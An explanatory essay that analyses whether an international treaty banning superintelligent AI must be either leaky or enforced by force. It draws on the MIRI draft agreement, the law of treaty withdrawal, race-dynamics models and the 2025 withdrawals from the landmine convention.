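# Treaty withdrawal and the choice between a leaky and a coercive ban on advanced AI

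## What an AI ban would forbid and how states leave treaties

A treaty banning advanced AI would commit states not to build AI systems above some level of capability, and not to let anyone within their borders build them. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a ban fear that people could not control such a system and that it might kill or permanently disempower humanity. No such treaty exists, but researchers have published drafts, which raise the old arms control problem of how to deal with a member that wants to leave. If members may leave freely, one of them can withdraw and build what the others have given up. Preventing this would require someone to be ready to stop a sovereign state, by force as a last resort. How serious the problem is depends partly on what a ban would forbid and partly on existing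 international law about leaving treaties.

### The prohibitions in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably end in human extinction, published a full-length draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China and open to all other states, that would halt the advance of general AI capabilities until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

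Article I of the draft bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody would want to wait and see whether a system meets that definition, so in practice the draft bans all unauthorised AI development that exceeds the agreement's limits. It presumes that any such development is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

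The main limit is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they concede that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use compute as a rough substitute that inspectors can measure. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code, data and compute estimate in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would not need permission. A lower ceiling of 10^23 applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Many of their developers have already released the weights (the numbers that make a model work) to the public, and no treaty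 could recall them.

These limits would ban new training runs of a size that was already common when the draft appeared, though people could keep using existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of 2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

To enforce a compute limit, inspectors must know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and place it in a declared site under supervision. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the cut-off to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. The cut-off fits the training limits, because a developer who stays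 under it can hardly break the prohibition on large training runs quickly. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues consider necessary in this case, though they say it is normally a bad idea. By their figures, better training methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in a little over four years. Eventually, home computers would be enough. The parties would therefore have to prohibit or supervise work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways of spreading one training run across many scattered machines. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow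 uses would stay legal. A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, because developing an algorithm, unlike running a large chip cluster, doesn't require a power supply that satellites can photograph. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and on an estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work.

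The limits a state accepted on joining could later change. The coalition's technical body could propose new thresholds, its director could impose urgent changes for thirty days, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide which changes to keep. A smaller member might see the rules tighten over ten years without ever having a vote. The agreement is meant to run for decades, so governments would also change many times during its life. Some members might therefore come to want to leave. The draft allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice, and it also has an article permitting military action against a superintelligence project as a last resort.

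### Why the draft is meant to cover every country

The argument for covering every country starts from how closely competitors follow one another. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they estimate that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These guesses date from 2025 and cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

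Scher and colleagues then compare their draft with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers forgo nuclear weapons. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea, a former member, has them too. The world has so far lived with those failures. Scher and colleagues hold that it could not live with even one failure of an AI ban, because they consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

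Someone who thinks superintelligence would be dangerous mainly in careless hands, or that other states could contain a rogue system, may find a ban covering most of the world's computing power well worth having, much as the NPT was worth having even though four more states acquired the bomb. A single missing country defeats the purpose only if one system anywhere can destroy everyone. Scher and colleagues believe one could, and this belief shapes the rest of their design. They expect that Washington and Beijing together could bring in nearly every other state by offering access to supervised AI infrastructure and, where that fails, imposing economic sanctions. States that stayed out would have no access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

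In December 2026, governments are discussing measures far more modest than a ban. Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026), but the British government plans a "Manchester Compact" for its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact consists of four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but the United States also planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

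### How treaties bind and end

If states concluded a ban, the general law of treaties would apply to it. Most of that law is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

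Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A state would therefore still be bound by the AI ban if a new government disliked it or its parliament passed a statute against it.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any duty in writing. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. The article's wording does not cover economic pressure, so the sanctions that MIRI's researchers have in mind for reluctant states would not by themselves invalidate a signature.

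Once a state has consented to a treaty, it can leave only by a route that the treaty or the Vienna Convention provides. Under Article 54 of the Convention, the two ordinary routes are to withdraw in line with the treaty's own terms, for instance by giving the required notice, or to withdraw at any time with the consent of all the other parties. The second route would be almost useless under an AI ban with global membership, because any one member could refuse.

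Treaties sometimes have no exit clause. Under Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless it establishes that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Either argument would be hard to make for an AI ban, because the ban's whole purpose is to prevent a disaster that one defector could cause. It might still succeed, since arms control treaties usually let members leave.

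Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this ground to end a treaty with Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Rapid progress in AI would be an even weaker ground for leaving a ban, because the drafters would have expected it. The MIRI draft also lists a long record of success in making AI safe among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. A government that announced a safety breakthrough could therefore make a case for amending the agreement, but would have a poor case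 that the change was unforeseen.

The procedure is also slow. A state that invokes Article 62 must notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

### Withdrawal, breach, suspension and staying out

Four situations can look alike because in each a state is doing what a treaty forbids or has stopped doing what it requires. They differ in what that state owes the other states.

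A state withdraws from a treaty when it lawfully ends its own obligations while the treaty stays in force for the other members. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory, in November 2020 after six months' notice, and the treaty continued without it. A state breaches a treaty when it breaks the rules while still bound by them, as the Soviet Union did by running a secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Suspension puts obligations on hold without ending membership. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and stopped carrying it out, but said it was not leaving. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. A non-party is a state that never joined a treaty or has left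 it. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so its 1998 nuclear tests did not breach it.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty must keep complying with it until the withdrawal takes effect. A government that begins a forbidden training run during its notice period has therefore broken the treaty, but one that begins the same run a day after the period ends has not, even though the danger to everybody else is identical. A state that leaves without any lawful ground has not withdrawn, and Article 60 classes its unauthorised repudiation as a material breach, the most serious kind.

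Suspension matters for a ban because one member's breach can release the others. Normally the remaining parties must agree unanimously to suspend a treaty over a material breach. Article 60 makes an exception for treaties under which one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, and lets each of them suspend the treaty for itself. An AI ban would almost certainly qualify. If one member were caught training a prohibited model, every other member, including any that had been looking for an excuse, could lawfully stop observing the limits and join the race the ban was meant to prevent.

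A state that has lawfully left an AI ban would be in roughly the same legal position as India under the NPT. It would still be bound by its other treaties and by customary law. A prohibition on superintelligence could in principle become customary law, but only if states in general came to treat it as binding on everyone. Until then, the members would have no legal basis for requiring the departed state to keep to the limits. The MIRI draft commits its parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states, but that clause binds only the parties and cannot oblige a non-party to stop.

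## The dilemma set out premise by premise

The claim that a ban on superintelligence must either let states escape or hold them by force follows from four premises.

1. If one state builds superintelligence, the ban has failed for every state.
2. Over the decades that a ban would have to last, at least one state capable of building superintelligence will want to leave.
3. If the treaty gives its members a right to withdraw, that state can leave and build.
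4. If the treaty denies them that right, the denial works only if other states back it with force.
5. So a ban is either leaky, meaning that a determined state can escape it and nobody stops it, or coercive, meaning that its members uphold it with sanctions, sabotage or armed force against states that reject it.

A further claim is that the coercion would then grow until the enforcing authority had more power to use force and surveillance than its founders agreed to. This prediction about institutions needs its own evidence, because someone could accept all five steps and still expect the coercion to stay limited.

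### How much harm one defector can do

Premise 1 would be false of most treaties, because one defector usually does limited harm. The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has 194 parties, as Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but the other parties' emissions cuts still slow the warming. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues that blocking one coal plant leaves the world a little cooler, whereas shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

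Nuclear weapons fall in between. A new nuclear state endangers its neighbours and may prompt them to arm, but it can keep its bombs in storage for decades. Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI safety advocates, argues that superintelligence, as those advocates describe it, can't be built and left unused: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." The remark appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who disagrees with Ash's conclusion.

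Premise 1 could hold for either of two reasons. The builder might lose control of the system, which would then threaten everybody, or might keep control and use it to dominate everybody else. The second possibility requires a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the system would provide that advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to match and undermined their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, rivals could start their own projects and keep rough parity.

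Even then the ban might not survive. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft agreement, expects that members would try to sabotage a state that rushed to build superintelligence. But members that had their own chips and doubted that the sabotage would work might stop complying and join the race. A defector can therefore destroy a ban without finishing its project, as long as the others believe that it might finish. In this weaker form, premise 1 is plausible even to people who doubt that superintelligence would kill everyone. However, the harm comes from building superintelligence or credibly attempting to, so a state that leaves because it resents the inspectors and then trains nothing has not defeated the ban.

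### The odds that some state leaves

Much of the support for Premise 2 is arithmetic. Suppose that ten states could build superintelligence and that each has a 1% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten stay for 30 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one leaves is about 95%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one departure falls to about 26%. To keep it below 5%, each state's yearly chance would have to be under 0.017%, or one departure in nearly 6,000 years of membership.

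Past treaties do not settle which figure is realistic. The treaties in Finke's survey include the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. It had two parties and lasted 30 years before the United States left, so it lost one member in 60 state-years, a rate of 1.7% a year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, had roughly the same rate, since Japan gave notice in 1934. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and has lost none in half a century, but most of them had no biological weapons programme to give up. The ten states in the calculation would be forgoing something they could build and might badly want, so the two smaller treaties are the closer comparison, although two departures are very little to base a rate on.

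The calculation also assumes that the states decide independently, that their yearly chance of leaving never changes, and that no other state becomes capable. If states left only in a general crisis, and such a crisis had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a departure within 30 years would be 26% instead of 95%, though all ten would then leave together. As training methods improve, the number of states that could build superintelligence might rise steadily from ten to thirty over the period. The chance of a departure would then be about 45%, even if each state's chance of leaving was only 0.1% a year.

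A state that leaves the treaty still has to obtain enough chips, train the system and finish before anyone stops it. If only one in ten leavers managed this, a 1% yearly chance of leaving would mean a 0.1% yearly chance of a successful escape, and the 30-year figure would again be 26%. On the other hand, the model counts only open departures, and a ban could also fail because states cheat while they remain members, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

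### When leaving looks worthwhile

How likely a state is to leave the ban depends on what its leaders think would happen if they built superintelligence. Suppose a leader sees a 95% chance of a gain, G, and a 5% chance of a loss, L, both measured relative to staying in the ban. Leaving then has an expected value of 0.95G − 0.05L, which is positive if L is less than 19 times G. For a leader who sees only a 10% chance of gain and a 90% chance of loss, the expected value is 0.1G − 0.9L, which is positive only if G is more than nine times L.

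*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out the same threshold from the other direction. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make restraint the better choice, provided the rival also holds back. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The essay treats nine as a conservative figure and 99 as plausible, since catastrophe here means losing control of the future and probably extinction. But one reader commented that the gain could also look enormous to an individual leader, who might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A 75-year-old dictator could reason this way even with an accurate estimate of the risk.

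These calculations treat staying in the ban as a safe baseline, but it is not safe if another state might build superintelligence first. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it builds, and so a 10% chance of disaster. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will choose the 10% risk over the 20% risk. They would be leaving a ban out of fear alone. The same reasoning applies to any member that suspects another of preparing to leave, so a rumour of cheating could set off the departures that the treaty was meant to prevent.

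### Whether informed leaders would defect

The gamble with 95% and 5% odds comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The site's page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* gives MIRI's main answer to premise 2, which is that people who expect some country to defect are imagining a leader who sees odds like those. MIRI considers the real odds far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. On this view, building one would be suicide, and a leader who understood this would want to join the treaty and help enforce it. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons against the wishes of nearly everybody, has never used them on its enemies.

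The North Korean example is not enough to support MIRI's argument. It suggests that an isolated and hostile government will avoid destroying itself, but it also shows that such a government will build a forbidden weapon if having it is useful. A half-finished superintelligence project might be similarly useful for bargaining.

A bigger difficulty is that well-informed people disagree about the odds. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, called its central thesis unproven. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI have tended to be around 5%. However, in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. So the gamble that MIRI attributes to leaders who misunderstand the threat is close to what a typical AI researcher has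 believed. A leader advised by such researchers would be informed in the ordinary sense, and whether that leader stayed in the treaty would depend on whether L was more than 19 times G.

Katzke and Futerman reach a conclusion like MIRI's without claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain. They assume, as people who favour racing do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project that threatened it. A state moving fast enough to gain a decisive advantage would have little time to work out how to control the system. Whoever controlled it would have overwhelming power at home, which would probably end democracy in the country that won.

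Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state thus does best by doing what the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing whatever the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and that an agreement would hardly need enforcing.

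The confidence a state needs in each of the others rises with the number of states. If any one of nine other states can spoil the outcome by racing, a state needs a one in nine chance that all nine hold back, so it must be about 78% confident in each of them. The payoffs are also only illustrative, and the result is optimistic because mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone is worth 2. The model is a good reply to the claim that rational states must race. It cannot show that actual governments would value the outcomes this way, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and informed and do not argue that real ones are.

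In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two states that each choose between careful and accelerated development, and leave the payoffs open. Suppose that a careful state has only a 20% chance of beating an accelerating rival, and that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second. A state that accelerates while its rival stays careful raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30. If both states value the harm from the added risk at less than 30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and will accelerate. If they value it at more than 30, mutual care becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration, and they still need some way to trust each other. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if it brings large benefits in the meantime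 and if a breakthrough is unlikely in any one round. That is a reason for a ban to offer its members benefits, such as supervised access to computing power.

Both models treat the two states as alike, but Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The team assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure the technology is possible, the team's formulas imply that two evenly matched states that trust each other will hold back once they consider catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state is already racing, the other will hold back only if it considers catastrophe nearly nine times as bad. A state that is far behind will join a pause only if it considers catastrophe more than four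 times as bad, while a state far ahead will pause readily. Roussel and colleagues use the term "Subversion" for the situation in which the leader pauses and only the laggard races.

The model probably understates the temptation to leave a long ban. In the model, a pause is a slower and safer route to the same prize, so a state that holds back may still win it. Under a ban lasting decades, nobody gets the prize, so the simpler calculation with G and L applies. For a state that expects to win if it leaves, a 15% risk then puts the bar for staying at 85/15, or about 5.7.

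All these thresholds refer to payoffs as leaders see them. Critics replied to Yudkowsky in April 2026 that even if superintelligence would kill whoever built it, many leaders see it as a prize and act on that belief. Roussel and colleagues also say that perception is decisive, but they are more hopeful because they think expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes since 2023 show a growing fear of losing control. The critics' point gives more reason to doubt that states will agree on a treaty than to doubt that one already in force would last, because the great powers would be unlikely to sign a ban unless their leaders were already frightened.

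But those leaders would not stay in office for 30 years. If ten states each change leaders every five years, the ban needs the support of sixty leaders. Even if each has a 95% chance of taking the danger seriously, the chance that all sixty do is about 5%. A successful ban might also weaken the belief that supports it, since younger leaders would have grown up in a world where the predicted disaster never came. On the same page, MIRI concedes that some government might fail to understand the danger and press ahead, and says that military force may then be necessary. Its answer to premise 2 is therefore that defectors would be rare and that members could deal with them by force, which is the coercive side of the dilemma.

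### What the exit clause changes

Whether a member may lawfully leave the treaty is a separate question from whether the remaining members stop outsiders from doing what it forbids, and there are examples of each combination of answers. Premises 3 and 4 both concern the treaty's text, and they make the choice between a leaky and a coercive ban look like a decision for the drafters, where the ban leaks if they include a right to withdraw and needs force if they leave it out.

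| | Others do not stop outsiders | Others stop outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Members may leave | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built nuclear weapons | MIRI draft: members may withdraw, but remain open to attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| Members may not leave | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights: North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, was told it had no right to leave, and faced no force | The American Union: eleven southern states seceded in 1860–61 and lost the civil war that followed |

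The two cases on the left ended in much the same way, although one treaty had an exit clause and the other had none. The clause does not decide what happens in the two cases on the right either. A state could legally leave the treaty under the MIRI draft. But under *Article XV* of the version on the book's website, it would still face Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. *Article XII* bases these measures on self-defence, and a claim of self-defence does not depend on whether the target ever signed. That cell contains only a proposal, however, and nobody knows whether governments would carry it out.

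Premise 3 is therefore true only where the right to leave also brings freedom from interference, and withdrawal does not oblige the other members to stand by. The withdrawal clause still gives the others some warning, because a state that can leave lawfully has a reason to announce its plans. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. If that is right, a treaty with no exit would have fewer withdrawals but more secret breaches. Finke would nevertheless omit the clause if every state capable of building frontier AI had joined, and recommends it mainly because a capable non-member might force the members to respond.

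Premise 4 leaves out ways of holding a state back without attacking it, such as cutting off its supply of chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. A coalition that included these suppliers could refuse to sell, and the chips already outside it would gradually wear out. This would work well against a state that never had many chips, but it would not remove the hundreds of thousands that a departing member might already have. Finke describes a system in which members collectively hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware and can shut it down by withholding them. A departing member would then have to replace its chips or break the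 locks. No such system exists at the scale a ban would need, and states would have to accept it long before any of them wanted to leave.

The definition of a coercive ban covers sanctions as well as strikes, although refusing to sell chips is a much milder act than bombing a data centre. A wider definition makes the conclusion that a ban must be leaky or coercive more likely to be true, but also less alarming. Many people who would reject a ban that depended on air strikes would accept one that depended on export controls.

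Doing without a treaty would not avoid coercion either. MIRI argues that, without an agreement, states that came to see superintelligence as a mortal threat might attack one another's projects. Katzke and Futerman expect the same of a nuclear power that was losing the race. An agreement with inspections and a way of settling disputes might make such attacks less likely, even if it allowed them as a last resort. A coercive ban should therefore be judged against the amount of force states would use without it.

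A ban can also be leaky and coercive at once. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. An AI ban might be coercive for most countries, which could not resist joint pressure from the United States and China, but leaky for those two, since each has a nuclear arsenal and a large share of the world's AI industry. If either of them withdrew, the coalition would have to respond without one of its two main enforcers.

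## Why treaties usually include a right to withdraw

The right to withdraw from a treaty helps persuade states to join and changes how they behave as members. Drafters of an AI ban could omit the withdrawal clause to make it harder for states to leave, but they would lose these effects.

### What an exit right does for a treaty

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that signs a treaty cannot know how the other members will behave or what its own successors will want. If it can leave when the treaty turns out badly, it risks less by joining. This should lead more states to ratify, and to accept stricter rules than they would if they could never leave.

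Suppose a state values a working treaty at 10 and sees a 20% chance that the treaty will turn out badly. If it did, the state would lose 100 if it had to stay, but only 10 if it could leave. Without an exit, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so the state stays out. Adding an exit raises the value to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, so the state joins.

But the other members can withdraw too. Suppose there are nine of them and each also has a 20% chance of leaving. In an ordinary treaty, where each departure removes a ninth of the benefit, joining is still worth about 4.4. In a ban that a single departure ruins, the benefit survives only if all nine stay. The chance of that is about 13%, so joining is worth roughly −0.9. The state would join such a ban only if each of the others had less than about a 14% chance of leaving. The numbers are invented, but they show why the insurance argument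 is weaker for an AI ban than for most treaties.

An exit right also gives a dissatisfied member a lawful alternative to cheating. A state that withdraws must announce it, normally months ahead, and follow the rules until it leaves, whereas cheats usually hide their violations. The withdrawing state escapes the treaty's penalties for what it does after leaving, and its reputation for keeping promises suffers less than if it had cheated. Helfer adds that abandoning a major treaty may still damage a state's reputation more lastingly than breaking one rule. He describes a permissive exit clause as a safety valve for members that would otherwise become habitual violators.

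A 1984 experiment suggests that defectors are more likely than cooperators to use a right to withdraw. John Orbell and colleagues let people playing a prisoner's dilemma leave the game for a fixed payment, and a larger share of the defectors left. The researchers had expected the opposite, since cooperators earn less than the players who exploit them. Most treaties work better without their least willing members, but an AI ban would not, because the states unwilling to hold back are the ones it is most important to bind.

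### How common exit clauses are

Most treaties have some way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found withdrawal provisions in 70% of them. She found escape clauses, which let a member temporarily set aside a commitment without leaving, in 19%. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no end date.

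Exit clauses are less common in security agreements. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) reports that 60% of the 142 agreements sampled in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) had exit clauses, but that more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, so they are weak evidence of what dozens of governments would accept in a disarmament treaty. Nearly all the large arms control treaties allow withdrawal. They usually require the departing state to give its reasons, but let that state judge whether the reasons are good enough.

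The most common notice periods are twelve and six months. Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that Koremenos found notice tends to be longer where a treaty has an enforcement problem, where members are tempted to break the rules while others keep them. An AI ban would have a severe enforcement problem. Even so, Finke suggests only four months for an AI agreement, which would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Koremenos and Nau analysed.

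States use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onward, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. Yet only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost any members. In some cases, a state left an old labour or shipping convention as it joined the replacement. Helfer left out treaties without an exit clause, so his count cannot show whether a clause makes withdrawal more likely.

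### Whether the clauses attract members

There is little direct evidence for the insurance theory. Environmental treaties resemble an AI ban in that outsiders benefit from other states' restraint. The best test among these treaties is in a working paper by Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. They coded the notice periods of 619 environmental treaties and modelled which states signed which treaties between 2004 and 2014, controlling for features such as a treaty's subject and existing popularity.

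The odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher for treaties requiring more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal than for those requiring exactly twelve. The odds were lower for treaties with shorter notice periods and for those that specified none, many of which may not allow withdrawal at all. This fits the idea that states want to be able to withdraw, and want plenty of warning before others do.

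But only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, had notice periods longer than a year. When Peacock and colleagues ran the model on data from 1994 to 2004, long notice periods were associated with fewer signatures. A state that had signed four treaties with a given notice period also had about twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed one, so governments may be signing partly because their lawyers recognise the wording. The study does not directly compare treaties that allow withdrawal with treaties that forbid it, only treaties with different notice periods. Drafters also choose these clauses with the likely members in mind, so expectations about who would join may have shaped the clause.

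### What an exit right costs

Once a treaty is in force, the same clause lets members leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. States that would prefer to cooperate may then do less to comply, because they cannot rely on the others. John Setear, a legal scholar who studied the treaties protecting the ozone layer, concluded that a bar on leaving was probably best. Helfer replies that this makes sense only when every relevant state has already joined. During negotiations, a bar on leaving can drive away the states the treaty needs.

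The harm an exit does also depends on what the departing state gives up. A country that leaves a trade agreement loses its lower tariffs, so members tend to stay even if they are free to go, but a country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits when others cut their emissions. An AI ban would be more like the climate treaty, since the other members' restraint would still make a departing state safer and reduce its competition in the race to build advanced AI. The MIRI draft offers members supervised access to computing power in an attempt to add a benefit they would lose by leaving.

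Helfer describes how a treaty that needs only a few members can avoid the conflict between attracting states and keeping them. The treaty takes effect only when all its intended members have ratified it, and after that none may leave. The five states around the Caspian Sea did this in their 2003 convention on marine pollution, whose drafters removed a withdrawal clause from an early version. A handful of states with advanced AI industries could do the same. The method works badly with many members, because any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

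Members can also bargain by threatening to leave. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the changes it wanted to airlines' liability, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. In such cases, the notice period sets a deadline for the other members. A state with a large AI industry could threaten to leave a ban every few years, each time demanding a higher compute limit or fewer inspections.

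States that expect to grow stronger have a particular reason to want a right to withdraw. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), Timothy Meyer argues that when such a state accepts terms that make leaving difficult, it gives up some of its ability to use its future strength to renegotiate. A country that expected its chip industry to catch up within ten years would therefore resist a strict exit clause, and the other parties would also have the most reason to fear that country's departure.

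One departure may lead to others. Germany, Italy, Japan and several smaller states left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War. In Helfer's figures, withdrawals also cluster in a small number of treaties. Clustering alone does not prove that states copy one another, because a shared change in circumstances can lead several to leave at the same time.

### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

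Landmines are the clearest recent case of states leaving a ban because the weapon had begun to look useful. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. No member left during the convention's first 26 years in force.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. All five parliaments approved. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The convention requires six months' notice and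 a full explanation of the reasons, so the withdrawals took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026.

The five governments followed the procedure, and no other member tried to stop them. Humanitarian organisations and some fellow members criticised them, but no one imposed sanctions. More than 160 states remain in the convention. The exit clause worked as Helfer's theory predicts, in that governments whose view of their interests had changed left openly instead of building up secret stocks.

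The clause may also have helped to bring some of them in. Finland, which shares a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, stayed out for over a decade because its army relied on mines. It joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by 2015. Nobody can know whether Finland would have joined a convention it could never leave, but a right to withdraw is meant to reassure wary states like it. Its membership lasted thirteen years, and it now has to rebuild its stocks from almost nothing.

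This case is less encouraging for an AI ban. The states that withdrew were in a region where a powerful neighbour had never accepted the rules and was using the weapon heavily in Ukraine, and they left at almost the same time. A common threat explains the timing better than imitation does, although acting jointly made each government's decision easier to defend. This is close to the general crisis considered earlier, in which departures are rarer but happen all at once.

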